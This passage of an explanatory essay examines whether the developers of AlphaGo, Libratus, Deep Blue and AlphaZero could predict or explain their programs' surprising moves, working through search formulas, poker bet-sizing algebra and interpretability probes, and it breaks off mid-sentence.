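*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) brings together accounts by two of AlphaGo's developers. David Silver, who was in Seoul, said in a 2020 interview that Go players learn from a very young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. Move 37 shocked them so much that they wondered whether the person placing stones for AlphaGo had made a mistake.

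Marc Lanctot was watching in DeepMind's London office, where his colleague Lucas Baker was explaining the game to the others. Baker knew both Go and AlphaGo's technology very well. Move 37 took him aback, and after a pause he said he would not expect to see it in a human game. The group spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be. Lanctot says he did not grasp how unexpected the move was until he saw the public's reaction.

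Both men spoke years after the program had won, so hindsight and the appeal of a good story could have affected what they remember. But if people who had built the program spent an hour or more guessing at its plan, as Lanctot says, they had not foreseen the move and could not explain it at once, regardless of how astonished anyone felt.

### What "1 in 10,000" measures

Google said after the match that the chance of a human playing move 37 was 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui describes the figure the same way in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*. The figure comes from a policy network that DeepMind had trained to predict human moves, though it is easily mistaken for AlphaGo's own evaluation of the move.

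In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016), Silver, Huang and colleagues describe training AlphaGo's first policy network on about 29 million positions from 160,000 online games by players with high amateur-style ranks (6 to 9 dan). On positions it had not seen, the best version predicted the human's move 57% of the time. A second policy network, trained by playing against earlier versions of itself, beat the first in more than 80% of games, but the search worked better with the first. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose from a more diverse range of promising moves.

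A player choosing at random among the roughly 325 empty points would have played move 37 about 30 times as often as the network predicted a human would. The network had therefore learned that strong players avoid such moves, but not whether they are right to avoid them.

### How the search could choose it

AlphaGo chooses its moves by running a large number of simulations, each of which follows one line of play from the current position. At each position along the line, the program takes the move with the highest value of

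Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to that move)

- Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move so far. It runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so a Q of 0.10 means a 55% chance of winning.
- P is the policy network's probability that a human would play the move.
- "Visits" are simulations. The total counts those through every move available in the position.
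- c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. Silver and colleagues used c = 5.

The first term favours moves that have done well. The second is a bonus for moves that a human player would be likely to choose and that the search has rarely tried. At the end of each line, AlphaGo averages two estimates of who is winning, one from the value network and one from a very fast playout to the end of the game. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most.

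An invented example shows how a rare move with P = 0.0001 can beat its only rival, a conventional move with P = 0.4 and a steady Q of 0.10. The rare move has no results yet, so its Q is set to 0 until the first visit. That visit raises its Q to 0.20, or a 60% chance of winning, and later visits keep it there.

| Stage of the search | Conventional move | Rare move |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulations, all on the conventional move | 0.10 + 0.020 = 0.120 | 0 + 0.050 = 0.050 |
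| About 47,700 simulations | 0.10 + 0.009 = 0.109 | 0 + 0.109 = 0.109 |
| After one visit to the rare move | 0.10 + 0.009 = 0.109 | 0.20 + 0.055 = 0.255 |
| After 1,000 visits to the rare move | 0.10 + 0.009 = 0.109 | 0.20 + 0.000 = 0.200 |

The low probability greatly delays the first visit to the rare move. After that, the probability hardly matters, because the rare move's results are better and every further simulation goes to it. After about 47,700 more simulations, it has more visits than the conventional move, and AlphaGo plays it. If the conventional move had been rated as even (Q = 0), the rare move's first visit would have come after only about 4,000 simulations.

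The real search was more complicated because it divided its visits among many moves, ran in parallel and rescaled the network's probabilities before using them. It could certainly run this many simulations, since each processor thread could do roughly 1,000 playouts a second and the large version of AlphaGo that played Fan had 1,202 processors.

Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, infers that the move must have had a very high Q to overcome such a low P. The playouts imitate human players, so she credits the value network, which had learned from 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play. This inference from the design is sensible, but it isn't based on the actual values. She also argues that the move was not inevitable. Training involves a lot of chance, and a second copy of AlphaGo might never have learned the value of such moves. Even the copy that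 played Lee might not have tried the move before its time ran out. Under the formula, every move with a non-zero P is eventually visited, because the bonus for an untried move keeps growing, but this can take longer than the time available in a game.

Whether the developers could have predicted the kind of move is a separate question. Silver said in the 2020 interview that people should not be surprised when such systems discover things unknown to humans, because self-play adds one small discovery to another millions of times. Bailey would have found it more surprising if self-play had led only to moves people already knew. Both are probably right that something unconventional was likely, but they said so after the event, and the same forecast would have fitted hundreds of other moves.

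### What the developers could read from the records

DeepMind's developers could examine AlphaGo's search in detail. Silver and colleagues show the search data for one position from an informal game against Fan. They give the value network's estimate for each possible next position, the average results with and without playouts, the probability that a human would play each move, and the share of simulations each move received. They also give the line of play that the search visited most, which is in effect a forecast of how the game will continue. Fan played a different reply, but said afterwards that he preferred the forecast one.

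A record like this makes a good trace explanation. For move 37, it would show that a human was very unlikely to play there, that the search kept returning to the move, and that the estimated chance of winning did not fall. But it would contain nothing about territory, influence or the centre. The move scores well because the positions after it score well, and each of those scores comes partly from a neural network with more than a dozen layers. That is why the people in the London office, who had access to the whole system, still had to work out the point of the move by discussing Go.

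The records were more useful for predicting the result. The American Go E-Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, said after game 2 that AlphaGo's estimate had favoured the program from about the midpoint. The professional commentators could not tell who was ahead.

DeepMind later combined the two kinds of explanation. In September 2016 it published long commentaries on the match, in which Fan Hui and two top Chinese professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, gave reasons for the moves. American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016) reports that the commentaries also included AlphaGo's numerical assessments from during the games.

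### Why the move was good

Most explanations of move 37 concern the centre of the board. Silver says the move made a beautiful pattern there that ended up winning the game. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. He calls the move decisive and says it showed incredible foresight.

*Stonefight at the Goke Corral* gives a more specific and modest account. The stone influenced both the centre and the top of the board. Lee felt he had to defend the top, so he never played a move that would have helped him on the right. Near the end of the game, AlphaGo forced him back two rows on the right. But the article says the move did not win the game by itself, and cites an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards. It suggests that the move's effect was partly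 psychological. Lee thought for about 15 minutes before replying, and in the last quarter of the game he was short of time and seemed to stumble.

AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later and stronger program, would have played one other exchange and then move 37. A recent KataGo network gives the move about a quarter of its total probability before any search, so the move is a fairly natural choice for a network that learned from self-play instead of human games. This counts against Bailey's view that the move depended heavily on luck in training. But KataGo analysis also suggests that Lee's reply was sound and that the estimated chance of winning hardly changed.

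Move 37 was therefore a good move, but probably not a decisive one. Hassabis's story about the well-placed stone is what one would expect from hindsight, since in any game AlphaGo won, some early stone would turn out to be useful a hundred moves later. AlphaGo also didn't need to predict where the fighting would be, because a value network can learn that positions with such a stone tend to lead to wins.

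People have used KataGo to test the move, but no one has tested the explanation about central influence as directly. Researchers could ask players who accept the explanation to judge similar positions, some where a fifth-line shoulder hit works and some where it doesn't, and compare their answers with KataGo's.

### Moves that looked slack

AlphaGo also played moves that seemed slack because they gave up points it could have kept. These moves make sense because DeepMind trained it with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin. Suppose one move wins by half a point 95% of the time and another wins by 20 points 85% of the time. Their expected rewards are 0.90 and 0.70, so AlphaGo should play the first, even though a spectator counting territory will think it gave up nearly 20 points.

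Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, suggested an explanation for why professionals had thought Lee was doing well in games he was losing. They expected a strong opponent to build a visible lead, but AlphaGo may have been steadily raising its chance of winning while the board still looked even. He doubted that AlphaGo was hiding its strength from Lee on purpose, since it had trained against itself and probably had no model of humans.

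AlphaGo's objective implies only that it should be indifferent to the margin, not that it should prefer a small one. A large lead is insurance, so a program trained only to win might well try to build one early. To predict slack moves, one also has to know that the program will often be ahead and that the safest way to stay ahead in Go often gives up points. With those two facts, the prediction is easy. When the program is behind, the same reasoning predicts risky moves, because a risky move that might win is better than a safe one that loses by a little.

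Go programmers already knew that a program might stop playing for points in a lopsided game. White gets extra points, called komi, for moving second. In 2011 Petr Baudiš published a technique called dynamic komi, which changes this number during the search so that the program evaluates a lopsided game as close and keeps playing for points. Silver and colleagues cite his article and mention that AlphaGo does not use the technique. This kind of strategy was therefore predictable and had been documented five years before the match, although nobody could have predicted which points AlphaGo would give away.

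People can also use this explanation to excuse real mistakes. Yudkowsky argued that when a professional prefers one move and AlphaGo plays another, we should conclude that the professional misjudged one of them. He wrote this after game 2 and published it while AlphaGo was winning game 3. By the time the article appeared on the Future of Life Institute's website, AlphaGo had lost game 4, and he had added a warning that the loss partly invalidated it. He now thought that most of AlphaGo's "stupid" moves were too clever for people to understand, but that a few really were stupid. Someone who can't tell the two kinds apart learns little from being told that the program is maximising its chance of winning.

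### Lee Sedol's move 78

Lee won game 4 with a move that AlphaGo's search had not prepared it for. On move 78 he placed a white stone between two black ones in the centre, a play known as a wedge. Google put the chance of a human playing this move at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37.

Such a small probability is less remarkable than it sounds. Suppose 200 of the empty points each had a probability of 1 in 10,000. A human would play one of them about 2% of the time, or nearly twice in the 90 or so moves that one player makes in a long game. Most of these moves would be bad. It is rare for a move to be strong when the network assigns it such a low probability.

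The low probability hurt AlphaGo more here than in game 2. AlphaGo uses the same formula for its opponent's replies as for its own moves, so a reply that people seldom play gets few visits. If the search hardly visited the wedge, its estimate for Black's previous move was an average over weaker replies and was therefore too high. Uberdude gives roughly this explanation in the Go forum discussion *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, based on an interview in which Hassabis put the probability at less than 1 in 10,000. The explanation fits AlphaGo's design, though Uberdude was guessing that the figure came from the policy network.

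Another player in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* pointed out that wedges are a basic technique, but that the position of the nearby stones made this one unusual. Michael Redmond, an American professional commentating on the match, had not anticipated it either. The American Go E-Journal reported that Lee had been trying the same strategy since game 2, so his eventual success was not pure luck.

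The failure was easier to explain than move 37, because the formula shows directly how a search can neglect a strong reply. According to Wikipedia, Aja Huang of DeepMind said in June 2016 that the team had fixed the weakness. Fixing the response to a known move does not rule out similar weaknesses elsewhere, and researchers later found a serious one in much stronger Go programs.

### What human players learned

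A later version, AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in October 2017, learned without any human games, so the developers could see which human ideas it would find by itself. Silver describes how, over 40 days of training, it discovered the standard corner sequences, called joseki, that players had refined over many centuries. It then dropped some of them in favour of sequences that people didn't know. Professionals now study these and play them in top competitions. Because the developers could look at the program at different stages, they knew when each sequence appeared and when it fell out of use. This record is more detailed than what historians have for most human joseki, but it doesn't explain why the new sequences are better.

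By April 2017, professionals were already changing how they played. Zhou Ruiyang said that "no move is impossible to play anymore" (quoted by Google DeepMind, 2017). *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured the change using more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The study covered the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, KataGo estimated how much lower the player's chance of winning was than it would have been with KataGo's own choice.

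The quality of play was fairly flat from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. Players also left known sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any previous game. Before superhuman programs arrived, these novel moves were on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, so novel moves were only 0.09 points worse.

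Shin and colleagues conclude that AI may have improved human play by encouraging novelty, but their figures support a weaker claim. Novel moves improved faster than other moves but still weren't better than them. Each game also has only one novel move among the 60 examined, so novel moves can directly account for only about 3% of the total improvement. Novelty could contribute more indirectly, because every later move in the game is played in a less familiar position.

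The study argues more convincingly that players had not simply memorised the programs' moves. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the rest showed a similar improvement. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. It improved, too, in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. The researchers also added 600,000 computer-generated moves to their database as if they had come before 2016. If players had been copying new moves from programs, many of their moves would no longer have counted as new, but the trend hardly changed.

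Players therefore learned something they could apply in new positions. This passes the teaching test for a domain explanation, but only for the programs' play as a whole. The study does not examine fifth-line shoulder hits, and it has no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs. Shin and colleagues leave open whether the programs caused the increase in novelty and whether novelty caused the better play. The players may have learned general principles, or may have improved because they could check every decision against a stronger player within seconds. A professional who practised this way may have a much better feel for when to play high in the centre but still be unable to explain it to a student.

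## Libratus's oversized poker bets

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Libratus at Carnegie Mellon University. In January 2017, less than a year after AlphaGo's move 37, it beat four poker professionals while making bets that good players associated with beginners. These bets looked as strange to poker players as move 37 did to Go players, but they are easier to explain because a few lines of algebra show why such bets can work.

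### The match

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards then appear in stages, with four rounds of betting. A player facing a bet can call (match it), raise, or fold, which gives up the pot. In the no-limit version, players can bet everything they have at any time. Libratus played the two-player no-limit game, and each player started every hand with $20,000 in play money.

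The match lasted 20 days and 120,000 hands. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) reports that Libratus won by 0.147 big blinds per hand. The big blind, the larger of two forced opening bets, was $100, so Libratus won $14.70 per hand. VICE News' *AI is now beating the world's best poker players* gives the final margin as $1,766,250. If the hands are treated as independent, luck would very rarely produce such a result (p = 0.0002).

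The professionals had reason to try hard, because they shared $200,000 in prize money, most of it divided according to how well each did relative to the others. Brown hoped that dividing it this way would discourage them from working together, but they compared notes from the start. At the end of each day, the team also gave them a log of every hand Libratus had held, whereas opponents normally see each other's cards in only about a third of hands. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, Brown called this "golden information" and said that many people were surprised the professionals still lost.

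The size of some of the bets surprised people too. According to Brown, a human might bet between $25 and $100 into a $100 pot, or $150 if feeling adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. A professional with the second-best possible hand would spend five minutes wondering whether Libratus had the best one or was bluffing. Brown says top players had long ignored overbets, which are bets larger than the pot, because bad players often bet everything they have for no reason.

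### How Libratus chose its bets

Dharna and colleagues describe Libratus as neural-network-based, but this is a mistake. Brown said on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Noam Brown* that it used no neural networks at all, which surprised many people in 2017. The program worked out its strategy with a method called counterfactual regret minimisation, which keeps a running score for every action in every situation:

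1. At the start, the program picks among the available actions at random.
2. It plays a hand against a copy of itself. One side tries every action at each of its decisions, to see what each would have earned, while the other side plays normally.
3. For each decision, the program works out the average earnings under its current probabilities. It adds the difference between an action's earnings and this average to the action's score, which is its regret.
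4. The next time it reaches the same situation, it favours the actions with higher regret.
5. The two sides swap roles and the program repeats the process a huge number of times.

Suppose the program has a worthless hand with $1,000 in the pot, and is equally likely to check (bet nothing), bet $500 or bet $8,000. It calculates that these actions would earn $0, $90 and $300 against its copy. The average is $130, so the regrets change by −$130, −$40 and +$170, and the program will bluff with $8,000 more often. The copy then learns to call more often, which makes the bluff less profitable, and the regrets shift again. Big bluffs can enter the strategy this way without anyone recommending them.

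In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of all these strategies approaches a Nash equilibrium. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even in the long run against any opponent if they alternate seats. Brown told Imbue that the aim was a strategy opponents could not beat even if they knew it.

Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many for this procedure. Libratus therefore solved a simplified game beforehand, in which it treated similar hands and similar bets as identical. It followed the resulting strategy, called the "blueprint", in the early rounds. From the third round on, it computed a new strategy for the rest of the hand during play, without grouping similar hands. It chose each new strategy so that the opponent would be no better off than under the blueprint, whatever cards the opponent held.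 This guarantee is approximate because it relies on the blueprint's estimates of what each hand is worth.

Each night, Libratus also identified the first-round bet sizes the professionals had used most and computed better replies to some of them. But it was not set up to exploit their habits. In the *Tuomas Sandholm* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Sandholm explained that he had left opponent modelling switched off because exploiting an opponent usually opens a player to exploitation in return. Libratus would therefore have made the same huge bets against an opponent who had never heard that they were bad, so Dharna and colleagues are also wrong to take the match as showing that a strong system will "exploit patterns in human expectations".

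### Why a huge bet can be right

A simplified last round of betting shows why overbets work. The pot is worth 1. The bettor has an unbeatable hand with probability v and a worthless hand otherwise, and can bet b times the pot or check. The opponent, whose hand beats only the worthless one, can only call or fold.

Let x be the share of the bets that are bluffs. A caller wins the pot and the bet, 1 + b, against a bluff, and loses b against the unbeatable hand. Folding earns nothing, so the opponent is indifferent between calling and folding when

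x(1 + b) − (1 − x)b = 0, which gives x = b/(1 + 2b).

The bettor should always bet the unbeatable hand. These hands come up a share v of the time and make up 1 − x = (1 + b)/(1 + 2b) of all bets, so the bettor must bet v(1 + 2b)/(1 + b) of the time in total. Since the opponent does equally well by calling or folding, we can work out the bettor's earnings as if the opponent always folded. Each bet then wins one pot, and the worthless hands that check win nothing. The bettor therefore earns

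v(1 + 2b)/(1 + b) pots.

The opponent also has to call often enough that bluffing with every worthless hand is not profitable. A bluff wins 1 when the opponent folds and loses b when the opponent calls, so it breaks even if the opponent calls 1/(1 + b) of the time.

| Bet (b) | Share of bets that are bluffs | How often the opponent calls | Bettor's earnings in pots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% | 1.33v |
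| 1 | 33% | 50% | 1.5v |
| 8 | 47% | 11% | 1.89v |
| 100 | 49.8% | 1% | 1.99v |

An unbeatable hand earns more with a larger bet, even though the opponent calls less often. A bet of b times the pot wins an average of b/(1 + b) pots on top of the pot itself, which is a third of a pot for a half-pot bet and almost a whole pot for a bet of 100 pots. The largest bet possible in the match was about 100 pots, when each player had put in only $100 and had $19,900 left.

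The algebra may also explain why overbets had a bad reputation. Suppose a player has the unbeatable hand 20% of the time but bets every hand, and the opponent notices and always calls. The player loses an average of a tenth of a pot per hand with half-pot bets, and nearly 60 pots per hand with bets of 100 pots. A player who never bluffs gains nothing from betting, because the opponent can always fold. Overbets are therefore good only with roughly the right mix of strong hands and bluffs, and anyone who had watched weak players try them would have seen mostly the wrong mix.

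If Libratus mixed bluffs and strong hands in the right proportion, studying the log could not have helped the professionals much. They could have learned that 47% of its bets of eight times the pot were bluffs. At exactly that rate, though, calling and folding are worth the same, so a professional who spent five minutes on the decision may have been choosing between two equally good options.

### Where real poker differs

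The simplified game assumes that the opponent cannot raise, that both players know v, and that the bettor has enough worthless hands to bluff with (with very large bets, this means v can be at most about a half). In real poker, the bettor seldom has an unbeatable hand, and before the last round a worthless hand can still become a good one.

This last difference matters most for the size of the bet. Suppose that the opponent has a better hand than the bettor's good one a share t of the time, and always calls with it. When this happens, the bettor loses b instead of winning 1 + b. If the opponent still calls 1/(1 + b) of the time in total, the good hand earns

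1 + b/(1 + b) − t(1 + 2b),

which is highest at b = 1/√(2t) − 1. If t is 12.5%, the best bet is the size of the pot. At 2% it is four times the pot, and at 0.5% nine times. At 0.5%, a bet of 100 pots would earn slightly less than not betting at all.

The theory predicts that the largest bets should come only when the shared cards and the earlier betting make it very unlikely that the opponent has the better hand. Researchers could use the match logs to check both this prediction and the predicted share of bluffs. They could also remove the large bets from the program's options and measure how much less it wins.

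### What the designers foresaw

Sandholm remembers giving Libratus about a 50% chance of winning, while betting sites made it a four- or five-to-one underdog. After it had won on each of the first three days, the betting odds were still only even. Sandholm's estimate is a recollection, but he made a broader forecast publicly in May 2015, just after his team's earlier program, Claudico, finished $732,713 behind four professionals over 80,000 hands. According to the university's announcement, he was confident that AI would soon clearly surpass top professionals.

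The designers also knew that, with enough computing, the regret method would come close to an equilibrium in the simplified game. This gave them a better reason to expect strong play than a record of past wins would have, because an equilibrium strategy remains strong against new opponents. But they couldn't predict from this which human habits the program would depart from.

Letting the program bet ten times the pot was an easy, last-minute addition, and Brown says "we did not think the bot would do this". When it did, he wondered whether something was wrong, but he changed his mind after seeing the professionals struggle.

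However, Brown had already seen huge bets about 20 months before the Libratus match, as a member of the Claudico team. In *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), the professional Doug Polk says that Claudico bet anything from 10% to 1,000% of the pot, and that no human would risk $19,000 for a pot of $700. *Great Read* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) describes the players staying up on many nights to study the day's hands and look for flaws in this style. Brown's surprise may date from Claudico, or he may have merged the two programs in memory.

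The bet sizes available to Libratus also suggest that its designers took large bets seriously by 2017. According to *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games* (2021), when Libratus opened the betting in the last round, it could bet 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 or 8 times the pot, or go all in. For its opponent, it considered only bets of 0.35, 0.65 and 1 times the pot, or all in. Brown and Sandholm say that they based most bet sizes on those common in earlier poker programs. People therefore chose the possible sizes, and the algorithm worked out when and how often to use each one.

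The designers had foreseen this kind of strategy, at least as a possibility, but not the particular bets. They couldn't have looked these up before the match, because Libratus computed its play for the last two betting rounds during each hand. A stored strategy would not have solved the problem either. Spice and Watts report that the designers were often as puzzled by Claudico as the professionals were, and that its strategy took up about two terabytes, far more than they could analyse. Each entry had a clear meaning, unlike a weight in a neural network, but nobody could read enough of them to see the overall pattern.

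Brown decided that the overbets were good because the professionals found them hard to face. That is weaker evidence than the algebra, because people also struggle with bets that are merely unfamiliar. Claudico also made huge bets and still finished behind, so the bets alone cannot explain why Libratus won. Brown attributes most of the improvement to the new calculations during play.

### What the professionals learned

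According to Brown, overbetting was one of the main things the professionals said they would do more of after the match, and it has since become common in high-level poker. Professionals now routinely train with poker software. Sandholm says that top players have adopted some of the programs' "Martian ways of playing poker". Both men helped build Libratus and have a stake in its influence, and neither offers measurements like those in Shin and colleagues' study of professional Go players.

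*Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy* (2019), however, says that the research had given aspiring players relatively few lessons they could readily apply. Many players already used the calling rate of 1/(1 + b), known as the minimum defence frequency. The article proposes another rule that is simple enough for people to follow, and finds that it performs significantly better. This is unsurprising if the assumptions behind the older rule often fail in real hands.

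People may not need to randomise as a computer does. *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games* examines eight last-round situations from the Libratus match, some with fewer bet sizes, and finds the best strategy that always plays the same hand the same way. In every case, this strategy kept about 98% or more of the value. A player can therefore bluff the right share of the time by deciding which worthless hands to bet, rather than choosing at random. But there are 1,326 possible two-card hands, and the right choice for each depends on the shared cards and the betting, so nobody can memorise every choice.

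Someone who has only memorised that the software bets four times the pot in a certain position does not yet understand the strategy. One way to test understanding is to change the position. If a new shared card makes it more likely that the opponent has the best hand, the player should bet less and bluff with fewer hands, because smaller bets should include a smaller share of bluffs. A player who can make both adjustments in unfamiliar positions and explain why understands overbets, even if the idea came from a program, and may be able to explain them better than the program's designers could in 2015.

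## Chess programs: what has been read out of them

Chess is a good game for studying a program's strategies because players have spent centuries naming its ideas, and programmers have turned many of those ideas into formulas. Anyone who wonders whether a program takes exposed kings into account can therefore at least say exactly what to look for. Where to look depends on how the program got its strategy. Programmers wrote most of the chess knowledge in older machines by hand, while AlphaZero and similar programs learned theirs in training.

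### Deep Blue's odd move

In May 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. IBM's *Deep Blue* quotes the company's C. J. Tan as saying that Kasparov had prepared to play a computer, but "we programmed it to play like a grandmaster". The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* gives an example. Players like to clear a file (a column of the board) of pawns so that their rooks can attack along it. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin taught the team that it is sometimes better to line up the pieces first and choose later when to open the file. The programmers rewrote the code accordingly, and during the match Deep Blue used the threat of opening a file to keep Kasparov on the defensive. The trace explanation and the domain explanation are almost the same here because the people who wrote the rule knew what it was for.

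Another of Deep Blue's moves apparently had no purpose. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's three designers, told the statistician Nate Silver that a bug had left it unable to select a move, so it picked one at random. Silver recounts this in *The Signal and the Noise*, published fifteen years after the match, according to an article that Chess Daily News reposted. Silver argued that the move badly shook Kasparov, who took such counterintuitive play for a sign of superior intelligence.

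If Kasparov did think this, his reasoning was sensible, since a strong player's strange moves are usually good. But Deep Blue chose that move at random, as Arbital's imaginary RandomBlue would.

The claim that there was a bug is better supported than the claim about what Kasparov concluded from the move. Campbell was in a position to know about the bug and had little reason to invent an embarrassing fault in his own machine. The second claim is Silver's interpretation, and Andy Boyd, of the University of Houston, writes that nobody will ever fully understand how the move affected Kasparov's play.

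Retellings also mix up two different moves. The journalist Klint Finley places the bug at the end of game 1 or the start of game 2, "depending on who's telling the story", and quotes a grandmaster's praise for a refined move that defended "while ahead". Deep Blue lost game 1, so that praise hardly fits a move near the end of that game. ChessBase's *Deep Blue's cheating move* separates the bug in game 1 from a move in game 2 that Kasparov found so unbelievable that he accused the team of cheating. He was suggesting that a person had helped the machine, which doesn't show much faith in its intelligence.

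The designers had built the program by hand, so they could at least determine what had caused the move. Someone with only the game record could have argued persuasively that the move was deeper than it looked.

### Probing AlphaZero for human ideas

Nobody could trace the moves of DeepMind's AlphaZero to rules of this kind. It learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games, and its knowledge is in the weights of a neural network. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human ideas in that network with probes, small models trained to read specific information from a network's internal activity. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik was on the team.

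"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" defines a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, an older version of a leading chess program, which had separate formulas for material (the pieces each side has), mobility, king safety, threats and so on. The researchers wrote another 116, such as whether a player has a pawn pinned to the king. They then randomly chose 100,000 games from ChessBase's archive of human play and, for a large sample of the positions, recorded the value of each concept and the activity in each layer of AlphaZero's network.

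The main body of the network has 20 layers, and the activity in each is a list of 16,384 numbers, z. A probe estimates the concept as a weighted sum of these numbers,

g(z) = w · z + b,

and training chooses the weights w to make this as small as possible:

(average squared error) + λ · (sum of the absolute values of the weights).

The second part is a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. This keeps the probe simple, so the probe has to find the concept in the network and can't compute it from scratch. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe also maps its output to a value between 0 and 1.

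McGrath and colleagues tested each probe on 30,000 positions it had not been trained on. A score of 0 means the probe did no better than guessing (or always giving the average), and 1 means it was always right. They also trained probes on the bare board, on an untrained copy of the network and on random numbers. The comparison with the bare board matters because the network can only rearrange the information it is given about the position so that a simple probe can read it.

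Many human concepts became readable in this way. In the longer first version of the article, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the probes for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position score above 0.75 after ten layers in a well-trained network. Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, were much harder to find. That may be partly due to the method, since a concept that depends on many pawns needs many non-zero weights, which the penalty discourages.

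### When the concepts appeared

AlphaZero trained for a million steps, and many concepts could be read out of it only from about step 32,000. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the output of its value network from a handful of human concepts, and tracked each concept's weight over training to see which ones mattered to its evaluation of a position. Material and space mattered first, from about step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility began to matter after step 8,000 and became important only at about 32,000. By step 128,000, the relative values of the pieces were close to those beginners learn.

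Kramnik studied games between copies of AlphaZero saved at different training steps. He thought the copy from step 16,000 had only a crude understanding of material, and it lost all 100 of its games to the copy from step 32,000. That copy lost 79 games and won one against the copy from step 64,000, mainly, in his view, because it misjudged king safety. This order, with material before king safety, is roughly the one that the probes and the fitted weights had given. His agreement is stronger evidence because he studied the games before seeing those results.

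The researchers trained the program more than once, so they could also see which parts of its development were due to chance. Its concepts developed in much the same way each time, but its choice of openings varied. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black's two main replies on the third move are a knight move, known as the Berlin defence, and a pawn move. Strong players now consider them about equally good. Two trained copies of the network gave the knight move probabilities of 93% and 89%, while two others gave the pawn move 89% and 86%.

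Someone who had studied one training run could therefore have predicted that the next would learn about material before king safety, but not which defence it would play. The designers couldn't have predicted the defence either, even though they knew the whole training procedure and the runs differed only in their random starting point.

AlphaZero's opening play also developed differently from that of humans. It started training by giving all 20 possible first moves about the same probability and gradually narrowed them down. In the earliest recorded games, people nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and their choices widened over centuries. McGrath and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the human records come mostly from experts, while AlphaZero's include its early training.

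### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe can read a concept the network never uses. Suppose a probe for king safety works well. Exposed kings usually have missing pawns in front of them, so the network may represent only the pawns, and the probe may be estimating king safety from them. Testing the probe on new positions doesn't rule this out, because the pawns and king safety are correlated there too.

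The usual remedy is to change one thing and leave the rest alone, but this is hard in chess. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that is under attack but can't move away without exposing its own king to check. Researchers could change the numbers inside the network instead, but this may put it into a state that no real position produces, and its output would then mean little.

Probes can detect a concept in AlphaZero's network even when it has almost no weight in the network's judgement of a position. One example is imbalance, a Stockfish term for which combinations of pieces each side has. Probes for it succeed in the early layers and fail in the last one. They can't show whether the network uses imbalance as a step towards something else or produces it as a by-product of other calculations.

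Probing therefore establishes which human words are likely to be useful in an explanation, but it does not explain the computation behind a move or the idea behind a strategy. The result was still worth knowing, because the program had never seen a human game and its designers could easily have found nothing they recognised.

### Do human concepts fade in the deeper layers?

In well-trained copies of AlphaZero, threats and, in some versions, material become harder to read further into the network, as imbalance does. But most concepts become readable over roughly the first ten layers and stay that way.

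Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a more general decline in another network, which has 270 million weights and plays at grandmaster level. Their probes detected concepts such as control of the centre and well-placed knights with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. If half the test positions contain the concept, random guessing would be 50% accurate. They got the same result with three detection methods, and describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations".

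This may go further than the evidence. When a probe fails, the concept may still be there in a form the probe can't read, or the network may have used it and then dropped it, as a person doing long division stops needing the intermediate remainders. The last layers have to produce a move, so they probably don't keep everything that went into choosing it. McGrath and colleagues similarly say that AlphaZero's later layers are either selecting the move or computing something that isn't on the list of human concepts, and that it will take new methods to find out which.

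### Searching for ideas that people lack

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, a later team with several of the same members (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for ideas in the program that human players do not have. A probe cannot find such ideas, because somebody has to name a concept before training a probe to detect it.

They started from AlphaZero's choices. When the program searches, it settles on one line of play and rejects others. If an idea lies behind the chosen line, they reasoned, then something in the network's activity should be consistently higher along that line than along the rejected ones. They assumed that this something is a direction, meaning a fixed set of weights on the numbers in one layer. To find it, they solved this problem:

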